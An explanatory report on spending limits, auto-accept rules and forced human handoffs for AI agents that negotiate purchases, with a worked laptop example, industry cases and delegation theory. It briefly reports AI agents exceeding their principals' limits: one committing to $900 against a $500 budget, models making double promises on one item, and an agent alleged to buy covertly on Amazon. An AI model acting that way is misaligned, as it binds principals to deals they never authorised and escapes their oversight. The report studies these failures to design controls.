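# Limits and human handoffs for AI agents that negotiate purchases

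## What is a negotiating agent, and what limits can be put on it?

A negotiating agent is a computer program that bargains over the terms of a purchase for someone else and often completes the purchase too. The person or firm it acts for is the principal. The other side of the deal, whether a person or another program, is the counterparty. A shop might use an agent to negotiate with dozens of customers at once, and a purchasing department might use one to settle terms with suppliers too small to justify an employee's time. Increasingly, both sides use agents, so two programs bargain with each other faster than people could. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes this shift in supply chains.

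Principals rarely give an agent full control. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (2025), from MIT's logistics center (CTL), describes how firms can hand over control in stages. At first the software only advises and a person decides. Later it may accept pre-approved clauses or move prices within set limits, and finally it handles the negotiation end to end. Even at that last stage it works within limits, so the firm still has to decide where to set them.

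### From first contact to payment

*GAIA* (Zhao and Li, 2025) proposes a design for agents that deal with suppliers and job candidates. The agent begins with a checklist of facts it must learn, and it may not start bargaining until the share of these facts it has learned reaches a threshold, typically 0.7. An agent that knows four facts out of six has a share of 0.67, so it has to ask at least one more question.

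The agent also needs facts about its principal. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees chatted for about five minutes with the company's model, Claude, and then sent agents to trade books for them. The agents' rankings of the books matched their principals' on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, but the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

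Offers and counteroffers follow, then an acceptance, and finally commitment, after which the deal binds the principal or the money has moved. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) ran the whole sequence with real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they would sell and buy, and their agents posted listings, haggled in the office chat system and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then met to swap the goods. Nobody approved a deal before it closed, and Anthropic said in a footnote that it did not think agents should operate this way in the real world.

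Discussing a price is different from being bound by it, though the two can look similar in a chat window. Zhao and Li would let a buyer's agent write "We're exploring options" but not "We commit to ordering 500 units by Friday." Their system checks each draft before it goes out. If it finds binding language, it rewrites the draft in tentative terms and asks for approval. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), a technology company's account of a travel-booking demonstration, separates the two more sharply. In that demonstration, prices mentioned in conversation are only informational. Conventional code, called the arbiter, issues the binding offers, and the consumer has to approve one before the system holds any funds.

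Accepting an offer may not complete the purchase either, because things can still go wrong afterwards. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a second-hand market in which offering, countering, accepting and completing are separate actions. A transaction counts as committed once someone has accepted an offer or the two sides have scheduled a meeting or shipment, but it counts as completed only when both sides confirm it.

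### A laptop worth haggling over

We will use one small example from here on. A seller's agent lists a one-off refurbished laptop at $1,000. The seller paid $700 for it and has told the agent to go no lower than $800. A buyer's agent may pay up to $900, because an equivalent laptop costs that much elsewhere.

The $900 is the buyer's reservation price, the worst price at which a deal is at least as good for the principal as no deal. At $901 the buyer would do better to shop elsewhere. We assume for now that the seller's reservation price is $800; how a seller should calculate that figure is a separate question.

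*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of bargaining models, puts the buyer's side into a formula. If *r* is the reservation price and *p* the agreed price, a deal is worth *r* − *p* to the buyer and no deal is worth zero. Buying the laptop at $850 is therefore worth $50, and buying it at $930 is worth −$30, which is worse than walking away. The seller's gain is *p* − 800. Add the two gains together and the price drops out:

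(900 − *p*) + (*p* − 800) = 100

Any price from $800 to $900 suits both sides, and negotiators call this range the zone of possible agreement. A deal anywhere in the range creates a total surplus of $100. As *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) explains for simulated bargaining, the price determines only how the parties split that surplus. Cognizant's arbiter, which receives both private limits, would pick the midpoint, $850. Agents that haggle usually know only their own limit, so they may settle anywhere in the range or walk away from a deal that both principals wanted.

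The limit a principal instructs an agent to follow can differ from the principal's reservation price, which is the worst price that would still serve the principal's interests. For example, a cautious seller with a reservation price of $800 might set the agent's limit at $830, so that only a person can concede the last $30.

### Four controls

The broadest control is the delegation limit, any bound on what the agent may commit to alone. It can cover price, total value, choice of supplier, contract terms or duration. Buyers and sellers both have reasons to set such limits. In the model in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026), a seller may restrict discounts or forbid the use of particular data, and a buyer may cap spending or require a minimum estimated gain.

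A discount floor is a delegation limit that sets the lowest price a seller's agent may agree to, here $800. A price ceiling is a delegation limit that sets the highest price a buyer's agent may agree to, here $900.

An auto-accept rule states which offers the agent may take without asking. It differs from a floor because an offer of $810 for the laptop clears the floor but may still be a poor one to accept on the first morning. eBay has a simple version in its Best Offer feature, where sellers can set two private price limits. Suppose the laptop's seller sets them at $870 and $800. (eBay excludes some categories from the feature, but the arithmetic is the same.) eBay automatically accepts an offer of $880 and requests payment, and it automatically declines an offer of $780. If the offer is $840, the seller gets a message and has to decide.

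That message is a mild form of the last control, the forced handoff, also called escalation. This rule makes the agent stop and pass the decision to a human. In Zhao and Li's example, a supplier asks for $65,000 when the approved range is $50,000 to $60,000. The agent pauses, summarizes the exchange for the principal and sets out options, such as keeping to the range or requesting a bigger budget. eBay's rule would reject an out-of-range offer without consulting anyone. Both systems keep to the limit, but only the handoff gives the principal a chance to change it. Zhao and Li's agent also hands off for reasons other than price, such as after two or three rounds without new information or when a counterparty demands the firm's client list before going on.

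The differences matter most when an offer looks acceptable on price. Suppose a buyer offers $880 for the laptop, on condition that the seller replaces it free if anything fails within two years. That price is well above the floor and above the $870 auto-accept figure. But if there is a 15% chance of a claim and a replacement costs $700, the clause costs the seller $105 on average, so the offer is worth $775, which is below the floor. A delegation limit on contract terms will catch this problem, which a test on the headline price would miss, and a forced handoff then sends the clause to someone who can judge it. Refusing outright could waste a good offer, since the buyer might drop the clause, or the seller might know that the laptop is sound.

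Existing designs restrict automatic agreement to extra terms. eBay's automatic responses do not operate when a buyer has attached such terms. Zhao and Li bar their purchasing agent from agreeing to custom warranty clauses without approval, even if a second AI model that gives tactical advice recommends accepting to close the deal faster.

Delivery charges cause a similar problem. If the buyer's ceiling is $900, a price of $880 plus $40 for shipping is within the limit if shipping is excluded and $20 over if it is included, so whoever writes the limit has to specify whether it covers shipping.

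The seller also has only one laptop to sell. If the seller's agent accepts $850 from one buyer and $875 from another, both deals pass every price rule, but the seller can honor only one. Wang and colleagues found that all five language models they tested attempted double promises of this kind under ordinary instructions. Their simulated platform does not reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, and sales arranged by private message tend to work the same way. A better price floor would not prevent this, so the seller needs to limit how many open commitments the agent may have for one item.

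### Fixed rules and free text

For decades, bargaining software followed fixed rules. *Kasbah* (Chavez and Maes, 1996) described an online marketplace built at the MIT Media Lab where each user filled in a form with a desired price, a lowest or highest acceptable price, a deadline, and one of three curves for how the agent would move from the desired price to the limit. Forced handoffs are about as old as the agents themselves, since users of this marketplace could also require their own approval before a deal became final.

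In the laptop example, each agent's price depends only on the day. The seller's agent lowers its asking price in a straight line from $1,000 to $800 over ten days, so its price on day *t* is 1,000 − 20*t*. The buyer's agent raises its offer from $700 to $900 over the same period, so it will pay 700 + 20*t*. The lines cross at $850, halfway through the eighth day. Later designs were more responsive. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites the formulas of Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), which calculate the next offer from the deadline and the counterpart's behavior. But in a program like Kasbah, the limit is one end of the curve. The seller's agent cannot ask for $790, because no step in the calculation produces that number.

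Kasbah's agents exchanged prices and item descriptions and answered each offer with "accepted" or "rejected". They could not discuss a warranty, and a buyer could not make an unusual request.

Agents built on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to read and write prose, can respond to almost anything a counterparty raises. In Project Deal, one buyer's agent argued the price of a folding bicycle down from $75 to $65 by pointing out that the bicycle needed repairs, though nobody had programmed a rule about bicycle repairs.

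The drawback of this flexibility is that the limit is usually just a written instruction. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models negotiate over electronics, cars and real estate. They gave each buyer's agent a budget and this instruction: "Only accept the deal if it's within budget; otherwise, reject the offer." The model bases its reply on that instruction and everything else in the conversation, including the counterparty's messages. This may be enough most of the time, but it doesn't rule out violations the way Kasbah's arithmetic does. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a violation from the experiments, in which a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally sold for about $1,000, and the agent committed to $900.

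Free text also makes it harder to tell when the parties have agreed. A person or another program has to decide whether "that could work for us" was a yes, whereas Kasbah's offers needed no interpretation. Zhu and colleagues needed another model to read each round, extract the latest price and judge whether the buyer had accepted, rejected or kept negotiating.

The two approaches can be combined. Cognizant's demonstration uses language models for the search and the conversation but does not let them set the numbers in a bid.

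### Too tight or too loose

Each of these controls can be set too tight or too loose. If a nervous seller raises the laptop's floor to $920, no price suits both sides any more and the possible $100 gain is lost. If the seller drops the floor to $700 to be sure of a sale, an agent that negotiates badly can sell the laptop for $720, which is $80 less than it should have accepted. The low sale price shows up in the accounts, but a missed sale usually leaves little trace, so the losses from tight limits probably look smaller than they are.

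Handing more decisions to people avoids some of both errors, but it takes up their time. If a reviewer's time costs $40 an hour, a five-minute review costs about $3.33. That is easy to justify on a laptop with $100 at stake, but in Project Deal, where the median price was $12, it would be more than a quarter of the price. Zhao and Li imagine a purchasing team running 20 negotiations in parallel. With three handoffs in each, the team would spend five hours on reviews while the counterparties wait. The laptop's buyer, who can get an equivalent elsewhere for $900, may not wait long.

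Some evidence on how much human attention agents take up comes from office work at Anthropic, which isn't negotiation but faces the same shortage of attention. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reported that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting on human input. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimated that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic is still considering how often a negotiating agent should interrupt its principal as it works out norms for agents that bargain, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which cites the Financial Times.

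## Where do such agents already buy and sell, and under what limits?

Most agents that shop for consumers in late 2026 pay the posted price without haggling. The people they shop for set spending limits and decide which orders need approval. Bargaining agents work mainly in corporate purchasing, where a company can use one setup with thousands of suppliers, and on second-hand marketplaces, where buyers already expect to haggle.

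### Walmart's smaller suppliers

Walmart negotiates with some of its suppliers through a chatbot made by the California company Pactum. In 2023, it used the chatbot for smaller contracts covering equipment for its own use, not goods for resale, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. At large companies, about a fifth of suppliers typically account for 80% of the purchasing budget, and purchasing staff concentrate on those, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*. Companies usually offer the rest standard terms without negotiating. A chatbot can hold 2,000 negotiations at once, so it can negotiate with these suppliers too.

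The company's staff set the limits before any conversation starts by choosing which suppliers to approach and which trade-offs the chatbot may offer. A supplier might give a discount in return for faster payment. It might get 60 days' written notice of termination instead of a clause that lets the customer leave at any time, or a chance to sell a wider range of products. Once those choices are in the software, the chatbot negotiates with the supplier's representative without staff involvement.

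Each of these trades needs its own limit. Suppose Walmart owes a supplier $100,000 in 60 days, and the supplier offers 2% off for payment in 10. The discount saves Walmart $2,000. At a 5% annual cost of capital, paying $98,000 fifty days sooner costs about $670, so Walmart gains about $1,330. If the discount were below roughly 0.7%, Walmart would lose by accepting, even though the price had fallen. A price ceiling would not prevent that, so someone has to tell the chatbot the smallest discount to accept for early payment.

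According to Pactum's *Can AI Really Negotiate?* (2026), customers using the company's current product set price thresholds, ranges for contract terms and policies for each category of purchase, and any offer outside these limits goes immediately to an employee. Pactum gives no figure for how often this happens, which matters because a system that hands over half its negotiations would save much less labor than one that hands over a twentieth.

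It is also unclear how much freedom the software has inside the limits. MIT Sloan Management Review, drawing on research that ran into 2023, described such procurement tools as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs produce the same outcome. That would make them more like Kasbah's fixed curves than a language model following a written instruction. Pactum now says its agents adapt in real time to what a supplier writes, so the older description may not fit the current product.

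Pactum put Walmart's average savings at 3% in 2023. MIT Sloan Management Review later reported 7% to 10%, after Walmart had extended the chatbot to mid-sized suppliers and several countries. Neither figure shows that the software bargains better than a person, because many of these suppliers had been on standard terms and the alternative to the chatbot was often no negotiation at all. Walmart also made concessions, such as earlier payment, in return for some of the discounts. The MIT Sloan article also reports that Walmart International gained at least 5% over traditional negotiation on over $7 billion of spending, but that covers every kind of automated negotiation, including online auctions in which suppliers bid against each other.

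Suppliers seem to like negotiating with the chatbot. Fox Business reported that about 75% preferred it to a human negotiator, and Pactum now puts the share at 85%. In follow-up surveys of Walmart's smaller suppliers, 83% liked being able to make a counteroffer and 67% found the system easy to use. Many of these suppliers would realistically have been offered a form contract otherwise, which probably explains some of the enthusiasm.

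Procurement Magazine (2026) reported in July that Walmart was still using Pactum's software at scale to negotiate payment terms and price discounts.

### Approval before or after the bargaining

MIT CTL places Walmart at the last of its three stages, full autonomy, because Walmart's AI settles replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval. At the first stage, which is assisted, a multinational utilities company uses software from Luminance, a legal AI company, to find contracts it could renew early at a discount. The software drafts the new contract and may prepare the email, but it does not send anything to the supplier. At the second stage, which is semi-autonomous, software at the Danish shipping company Maersk negotiates and a human expert approves the final agreement.

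Maersk's staff also limit what its chatbot can negotiate. The company uses the chatbot mainly for inland transport, where there is too little traffic to justify an auction. Maersk awards a region to a supplier in advance, and the chatbot negotiates when the company needs the service, so the chatbot does not choose the supplier.

Even full autonomy therefore involves a human decision. Walmart's staff approve a range of deals beforehand, while Maersk's experts approve each deal at the end. Approval beforehand takes less labor and lets deals close at any hour, but nobody looks at a strange result before it binds the company. That risk is easier to tolerate in routine restocking, where each deal is small and the next one comes soon, than in a ten-year lease.

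Maersk also has a gentler option than refusal when a supplier asks too much. If a market has few suppliers, or their prices differ widely, its software invites quotes and answers each with a traffic light. Green means the price is competitive, amber means it is close, and red means it is not competitive. Maersk's staff have agreed on a target price, which the suppliers cannot see. Bidding stays open for a few days, so a supplier with a red light can seek discounts from its own subcontractors and try again. The drawback is that, if the target price sets the colors, a supplier can roughly work out the target by lowering its quote in small steps until it sees green.

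### A seller's agent on Xianyu

People who sell a few of their own things are often offline when a buyer writes, and many are poor hagglers. *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built at Alibaba for individual sellers on Xianyu, one of the largest second-hand marketplaces in China. Thousands of sellers have tested it. Each sale has a bottom price that limits how far the agent can discount.

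The agent first uses a language model to identify the buyer's offer, which may be a sum or a phrase like "How about a 20% discount?" For the $1,000 laptop, the model would have to convert that phrase to $800. A model then takes into account how the buyer might respond and picks one of seven actions, such as proposing a price, countering, refusing to go lower or agreeing to a deal. If the action requires a number, a simple formula draws one at random from a range based on the buyer's latest offer and the bottom price. Finally, a model writes the reply using that number.

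The formula can only produce numbers within its range, so the agent's counteroffers can't fall below the bottom price as long as the range doesn't. Acceptances are less protected because a language model decides when to agree.

The agent's sales talk can also cost the seller money. The system picks a persuasion technique at random for each turn to keep its replies from becoming repetitive. One technique is to add a gift or free shipping. If the laptop sells for $810, free shipping that costs the seller $40 would take the sale below the floor. Another technique is to promise good after-sales service, which raises the same problem as the two-year replacement clause.

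When a buyer will not meet the bottom price, the agent refuses. None of its seven actions passes the decision to the seller. *FaMA* (2025), which proposes a broader assistant for such marketplaces, describes the agent as bargaining without the seller's direct intervention. A handoff would bring back the delay the agent is meant to remove. But without one, the seller may never hear about an offer they would have accepted, such as $790 from a neighbor with cash in hand.

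In tests, the full agent reached a deal in 69% of conversations, compared with 55% for a basic version. Keeping track of the buyer's price raised the rate to 68% by itself. The tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o to determine whether the two sides had agreed and at what price, so the rates count agreements in chat, which may not have led to completed sales.

Kong and colleagues also scored how good the prices were for the seller:

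(agreed price − bottom price) ÷ (asking price − bottom price)

The full agent averaged 0.154 and the basic version 0.048. For the laptop, those scores correspond to about $831 and $810, so both versions conceded most of their bargaining range. It is hard to tell from these scores whether the agent respected its floor, because the researchers count any negative result as zero, so a sale at $750 would score the same as one at $800.

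### Agents with a Walmart account

Walmart also sells to agents. Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (October 2026) introduced Agent Profiles, a gateway for connecting outside agents to its systems, and new terms of use for them. A customer registers each AI assistant as a separate profile within an ordinary Walmart account. The customer can then require approval for every purchase or let the agent buy alone up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. Walmart compared this to adding an authorized user to a credit card.

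Unlike a human cardholder, the agent never sees the card details, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026). Customers can revoke its access at any time, and Walmart can block an agent that breaks its rules, according to CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*.

Meta's personal agent, Muse, began shopping through the gateway in late November. etailment's *Walmart* (2026), from the German trade press, describes the service as an early, invitation-only test version. Inside the gateway, Muse may complete a purchase alone if it stays within the customer's limits, though Walmart can still require an extra approval. Outside the gateway, Walmart requires a person to approve every purchase an agent makes.

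A $100 limit can apply to each order or to total spending. If it applies to each order, an agent can place four $60 orders and spend $240 without asking. If it applies to the total, the second order would bring spending to $120 and need approval. Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta’s Muse shop its shelves* describes the agent as free to spend "up to that amount without seeking approval each time", which sounds like a limit on the total. A limit on the total also needs a reset date, or the agent will eventually need approval for every purchase.

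Muse does not bargain on Walmart's website, where it pays the same prices as anyone else. It passes on the customer's list and Walmart finds the matching products, according to the company's announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026). The seller's own system therefore strongly influences what the buyer's agent sees. A $200 limit stops Muse from buying a $250 blender, but it still allows one that costs much more than a $60 model the customer would have liked just as much.

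Approval can catch mistakes that a spending limit misses. For Tom's Guide's *Walmart now lets Meta Muse AI do your Black Friday shopping*, a reporter asked Muse for a gift for a husband who does a lot of yard work. Muse paused to show its choices before buying, and many were things he already owned, though they could all have been within budget. The reporter told readers they would still have to approve the purchase, whereas etailment describes unattended checkout. Walmart can demand extra approvals, which may explain the difference.

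Muse can apparently haggle elsewhere. In The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a columnist says the agent found a cheaper internet plan from the columnist's existing provider. Before any bargaining began, it asked whether it should phone the company's customer service line and "ask for the retention team" to lower the bill.

### Cards and payment networks

Payment companies can set limits that apply to an agent across different shops. In 2026 Visa connected its network to ChatGPT, so the chatbot can potentially buy from any merchant that accepts Visa. The Los Angeles Times article *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping* gives an example in which a customer asks for wireless headphones under $150, and ChatGPT finds a pair and pays for it. This is another purchase at the posted price. Visa says customers will be protected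 by spending limits, required approval steps and approved merchants.

OpenAI's Instant Checkout feature made frequent errors, and few merchants adopted it. OpenAI charged them 4% of each sale. It retired the feature in March 2026.

Visa expects that, at first, agents will notify customers and get their approval for most purchases. Jack Forestell, the company's chief product and strategy officer, does not expect that to last. After a thousand such approvals, he suggested, the agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?" That would turn a forced handoff into an auto-accept rule based on the customer's past approvals. A thousand good purchases of diapers and groceries are decent evidence that the agent will buy the next pack of diapers well, but much weaker evidence that it will buy the right plane ticket, so a sensible version of the offer would cover only the kinds of purchase the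 customer has already approved.

Another consumer agent, Anthropic's Claude Duet, works in the background across a user's apps and can make online purchases with the user's approval, according to The Straits Times, which reported the agent's preview release in October.

Businesses are getting similar tools. PYMNTS describes corporate cards that let AI agents pay vendors, book travel and buy supplies without an employee entering the payment details each time. The business controls the cards with spending limits, merchant restrictions and approval policies. Mastercard has announced that agents will be able to buy services for businesses. For example, a coffee shop planning a launch could authorize an agent to buy services from web and advertising companies.

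A limit on a card is not the same as a price ceiling. If the laptop's buyer gives an agent a card with a $1,000 limit, the card will cover a purchase at $930, which is above the buyer's reservation price. The card limits the damage from a bad deal, but the agent still needs an instruction about what the item is worth. (A later section compares the places where a principal can enforce such a limit.)

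Chief financial officers seem more willing to take an agent's advice than to let it move money. In a PYMNTS survey, 52% would use autonomous AI to recommend changes to cash holdings or the timing of payments, but fewer than one in three would let it reallocate budgets. Although the survey did not cover purchases, the gap resembles the one between MIT CTL's assisted and autonomous stages.

### Shops that turn agents away

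An agent with the customer's permission, a working Visa card and a well-chosen spending limit may still be unable to buy, because the shop also has to allow it. Amazon mostly refuses outside agents while promoting its own shopping tools, Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me. In November 2025 it sued the startup Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's Comet browser agent covertly made purchases on Amazon's marketplace. When Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026, users saw a notice that unauthorized AI agents violate its conditions of use. It has also moved to restrict agents from Google and OpenAI.

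Amazon argues that outside agents should operate openly and respect a retailer's decision about whether to take part. It said that it had asked Meta to remove its site from Muse's shopping service and that Meta had declined. Digiday reports that Amazon also suggested that Muse could capture customers' login details. Meta disputed this and said Muse cannot see passwords or payment details.

Amazon also has a commercial motive for barring agents from imitating humans or evading the tests that websites use to screen out bots. EMARKETER interprets these rules as a way to protect Amazon's advertising business, which brought in more than 10% of the company's net revenue. An agent that goes straight to the right product gives sponsored listings less chance to influence the purchase. Walmart also has advertising to protect, but its gateway lets it keep some control over what agents see.

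Home Depot's chief information officer, Angie Brown, said the company will admit agents that identify both themselves and the customer they act for, according to PYMNTS. The company is in talks with Meta about how Muse should do this.

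## How should the seller's floor and the buyer's ceiling be set?

So far we have assumed that the laptop seller's reservation price is $800. The seller can set this price by working out what the laptop is worth if it doesn't sell today.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that another buyer will pay $900 within a month. If nobody does, a dealer will take the laptop for $600. Relisting it, storing it and answering more messages costs $40 either way. Keeping the laptop is then worth

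0.8 × 900 + 0.2 × 600 − 40 = $800

An offer of $810 beats waiting and an offer of $790 does not.

The $700 that the seller paid is not part of this sum because that money is gone whether the laptop sells today, next month or never. Suppose a new model comes out, the chance of a later sale falls to 50%, the likely price falls to $700 and the dealer now offers $450. Keeping the laptop is then worth only $535, so the seller should take $600 today even though that is $100 less than the laptop cost.

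Replacement cost can matter, though. This laptop is a one-off, but a shop that stocks the model can sell one today, reorder, and still have one for next month's buyer. If a replacement costs $740, the shop's floor is $740. If the supplier raises its price to $780, the floor rises to $780, even for units the shop bought at $700. If a replacement costs more than the $800 value of keeping the laptop, reordering is no longer worthwhile and the floor stays at $800. The floor is therefore the lower of the replacement cost and the value of keeping the item.

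These limits depend on estimates that go out of date. The laptop's floor falls by $30 for every ten-percentage-point drop in the chance of a later sale, and rises to $860 if someone else makes a firm offer of that amount. The calculation also treats an expected $800 as equal to $800 in hand. That is reasonable for a shop with hundreds of laptops, but a seller who needs rent money by Friday might sensibly accept less.

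### The buyer's ceiling

The buyer's calculation starts from what happens if this deal fails. Earlier, an equivalent laptop simply cost $900 elsewhere. More realistically, the buyer might have a 50% chance of finding one for $850, might otherwise have to pay $920, and might value the extra searching at $15:

0.5 × 850 + 0.5 × 920 + 15 = $900

The cost of delay raises the buyer's ceiling and lowers the seller's floor. However, the ceiling can't exceed what the laptop is worth to the buyer in use. If that is only $870, the ceiling is $870, because the buyer is better off going without the laptop than paying more.

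The buyer's ceiling should be based on what the purchase is worth to them, not on their account balance or card limit, which only show what they can pay. Getting paid raises a buyer's balance but doesn't make the laptop more useful to them. The balance matters only when it is less than what the purchase is worth. A buyer with $650 and no credit can't pay $900, however good the deal.

The buyer's ceiling should depend on quantity. A buyer might value one laptop at $900 but a second, as a spare, at only $600. The most to pay for two is then $1,500, but a ceiling of $900 each would allow $1,800. *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2025) studies an organization that buys through a division that knows more about the organization's needs but is too willing to spend. Under certain assumptions about suppliers' costs, the organization does best by setting a maximum price for each quantity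 and letting the division make any offer below it.

### How much room to leave above the floor

At $800 the seller is indifferent between selling and waiting, so the agent should never go lower. That doesn't mean the agent should be free to go as low as $800, because an agent that discounts too readily will sell at that price to buyers who would have paid $880.

Economists call this the delegation problem. The principal announces a set of permitted decisions, and an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different picks one. The principal can't correct the agent's choices by adjusting the agent's pay case by case. The literature goes back to Bengt Holmström, whose papers include *On The Theory of Delegation* (1980). *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives conditions under which the best set is an unbroken range, and shows that they hold when the two parties' preferences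 are close enough. *The Theory of Optimal Delegation With an Application to Tariff Caps* (Amador and Bagwell, 2013) gives conditions for a broader class of problems and applies them to trade agreements. *Delegation Theory and the Delegation of Tariff-Negotiation Authority* (Bagwell and Amador, 2019) later applied the theory to human negotiators, examining the authority to negotiate tariffs that US law has delegated since 1934.

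Suppose the discount that a sale of the laptop justifies is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20% of the $1,000 list price. The agent can tell what discount is justified, but the seller can't. The agent always prefers to give 5 percentage points more than is justified. The seller's loss is the square of the gap between the discount given and the discount justified, so a 10-point error is four times as bad as a 5-point error.

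Let the agent give any discount up to a cap, *c*. When the justified discount is below *c* − 5, the agent gives its preferred 5 points too much, the loss is 25, and small changes in the cap make no difference. When the justified discount is higher, the agent would like to exceed the cap and gives exactly *c*. In those cases the justified discount is spread evenly between *c* − 5 and 20, so its average is (*c* + 15)/2. With squared losses, the best single number for a group of cases is their average, so the best cap satisfies

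*c* = (*c* + 15)/2, which gives *c* = 15.

For any cap from 5 to 25, the average loss is

[25(*c* − 5) + (125 + (20 − *c*)³)/3] ÷ 20

| What the agent may do | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Give exactly 10% every time | 33.3 |
| Give up to 10% | 25.0 |
| Give up to 15% | 16.7 |
| Give up to 20% | 20.8 |
| Give any discount | 25.0 |

A 10% cap is as bad as no cap. The 15% cap sets the discount floor at $850, which is $50 above the seller's reservation price. It will sometimes stop the agent from giving a justified discount, but the seller accepts this in return for fewer needless ones.

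More generally, the cap should be 20 minus the agent's bias, so an agent that prefers 2 extra points should get a cap of 18%. Once the bias reaches 10 points, half the range, the seller no longer gains overall from letting the agent use its knowledge to choose the discount, and should fix it at 10%.

### What the 15% figure assumes

Squared loss penalizes a discount that is too small as much as one that is too large by the same amount. In haggling, though, a discount one point too small can lose the whole sale. Suppose buyers' limits are spread evenly between $800 and $1,000, and any buyer whose limit is below the floor leaves. The agent sells to each remaining buyer for $50 less than their limit, but never below the floor. Raising the floor by $1 then gains $1 from every buyer whose limit is within $50 above it, but loses the buyers whose limit is right at the floor, each of whom was worth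 the floor minus $800 to the seller. The gain and the loss are equal when the floor is $850.

The $850 floor is still better than the $800 floor, but only a little, with an average loss of $37.50 instead of $43.75. A seller who is unsure about the agent's bias therefore doesn't lose much by setting the floor slightly wrong. Part of the loss with the $850 floor comes from refusing buyers who would pay between $800 and $850, and a forced handoff for those offers could recover some of it.

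The even spread of justified discounts matters more. Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, notes that earlier work found a cap to be the best rule in the evenly spread case, then shows how it can fail in others. In a version of Jia's counterexample for the laptop, half the buyers justify a discount of 5% and half, perhaps trade customers, justify 18%. The seller allows only those two discounts. Without limits, the agent would give an ordinary buyer 10%, so it gives 5%, the closer of the two. It would give a trade customer 23%, so it gives 18%. Every buyer gets the justified discount, which no cap can achieve. A shop with distinct types of customer may therefore do better with a short list of allowed discounts than with a range.

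A seller with a new product may have no idea how often large discounts are justified. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for rules that limit the worst-case loss. It finds that the best fixed rule is full discretion if the agent's bias is at most half the range of justified discounts, and no discretion if the bias is larger. For the laptop, full discretion has a worst-case loss of 25. The 15% cap has the same worst-case loss, so by this standard it is no worse than full discretion.

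Rules that involve chance slightly reduce the worst-case loss. In He and colleagues' optimal rule, the agent can always give one standard discount, can never give the discounts just above it, and can sometimes choose from a higher range with randomly drawn limits. For the laptop, their formula gives a standard discount of 4.9% and a worst-case loss of about 23.8. Software could easily draw new limits for every negotiation, but a 5% improvement in the worst case is probably not worth the trouble of explaining to customers or an auditor why the limits vary at random.

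All these results also assume that the agent's bias is constant and that the seller knows it. A firm could estimate the bias by having experienced staff review a sample of finished negotiations and judge how much discount each one needed. If the agent gives some customers too large a discount and others too small a one, a single cap will work poorly.

### Evidence from human sales staff

Firms have long had to decide how far sales staff may discount. In an early study, Stephenson, Cron and Frazier (1979) surveyed firms in the hospital-supply industry. They mailed 220 questionnaires and got about half back, according to the literature review in Gangadhar's *Effectiveness of Price Delegation*, a dissertation at the Indian School of Business. They compared firms that required salespeople to charge list price, allowed discounts up to a set percentage, or gave full discretion. The firms that gave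 the least authority had the highest gross margins, and profit after paying the sales staff followed a similar pattern, according to Joseph's *On the Optimality of Delegating Pricing Authority to the Sales Force* (2001).

The lower margins at firms that gave staff more discretion over prices were surprising, because the industry paid commission on gross margin, which should have discouraged needless discounts. But the survey can't show that discretion lowered margins. Firms in tougher markets may already have had thin margins and given their staff more discretion so they could compete.

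Theory was more favorable to pricing discretion. In a 1986 model by Lal, letting salespeople set prices is as profitable as setting them centrally when the manager knows as much as they do, and it can be more profitable when the salespeople know more. Joseph added a problem that Lal had left out, that salespeople can offer discounts instead of putting in effort. In Joseph's model, a salesperson with full authority can sell at a low price to whoever is easiest to find. A price floor rules out those sales, so the salesperson has to look for customers who value the product highly. Either full or limited authority can be best, depending on how much effort that search takes.

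A larger study, *How to Organize Pricing* (Homburg, Jensen and Hahn, 2012), examined how business suppliers divide up authority over prices. Its summary, *The Performance Impact of the Organization of Pricing in B2B Firms* (Homburg and Hahn, 2012), describes a survey of 338 suppliers, with profit figures for 124 of them. Firms that gave salespeople a medium amount of authority were the most profitable, and paying staff on margin reduced some of the harm from giving them more. Sales growth, which the researchers could check for 187 firms, kept rising with authority, so a firm that judges its discount policy by sales alone would tend to give away too much. These findings are correlations, but the profit figures didn't come from the managers who answered the survey.

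In *Price Delegation and Performance Pay*, Lo, Dessein and colleagues (2016) measured pricing authority as the largest discount a salesperson may give without asking a manager, which closely matches a seller's floor. They surveyed 261 makers of industrial equipment about one salesperson each. Managers gave larger limits to more experienced and more capable staff, and smaller limits where technology or industry demand changed quickly. These are the limits firms chose, which may not be the most profitable ones.

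Their model also explains where a bias toward discounts can come from. Salespeople in this industry usually earn a share of revenue, so they have little reason to care about costs. For example, a machine might cost $200 to make and be worth anywhere from $300 to $1,000 to a buyer, with every value equally likely. A salesperson who doesn't know what the buyer will pay earns the most commission, on average, by asking $500, but the firm would earn the most profit at $600. If the salesperson does know, the conflict disappears, because charging that amount maximizes both revenue and profit.

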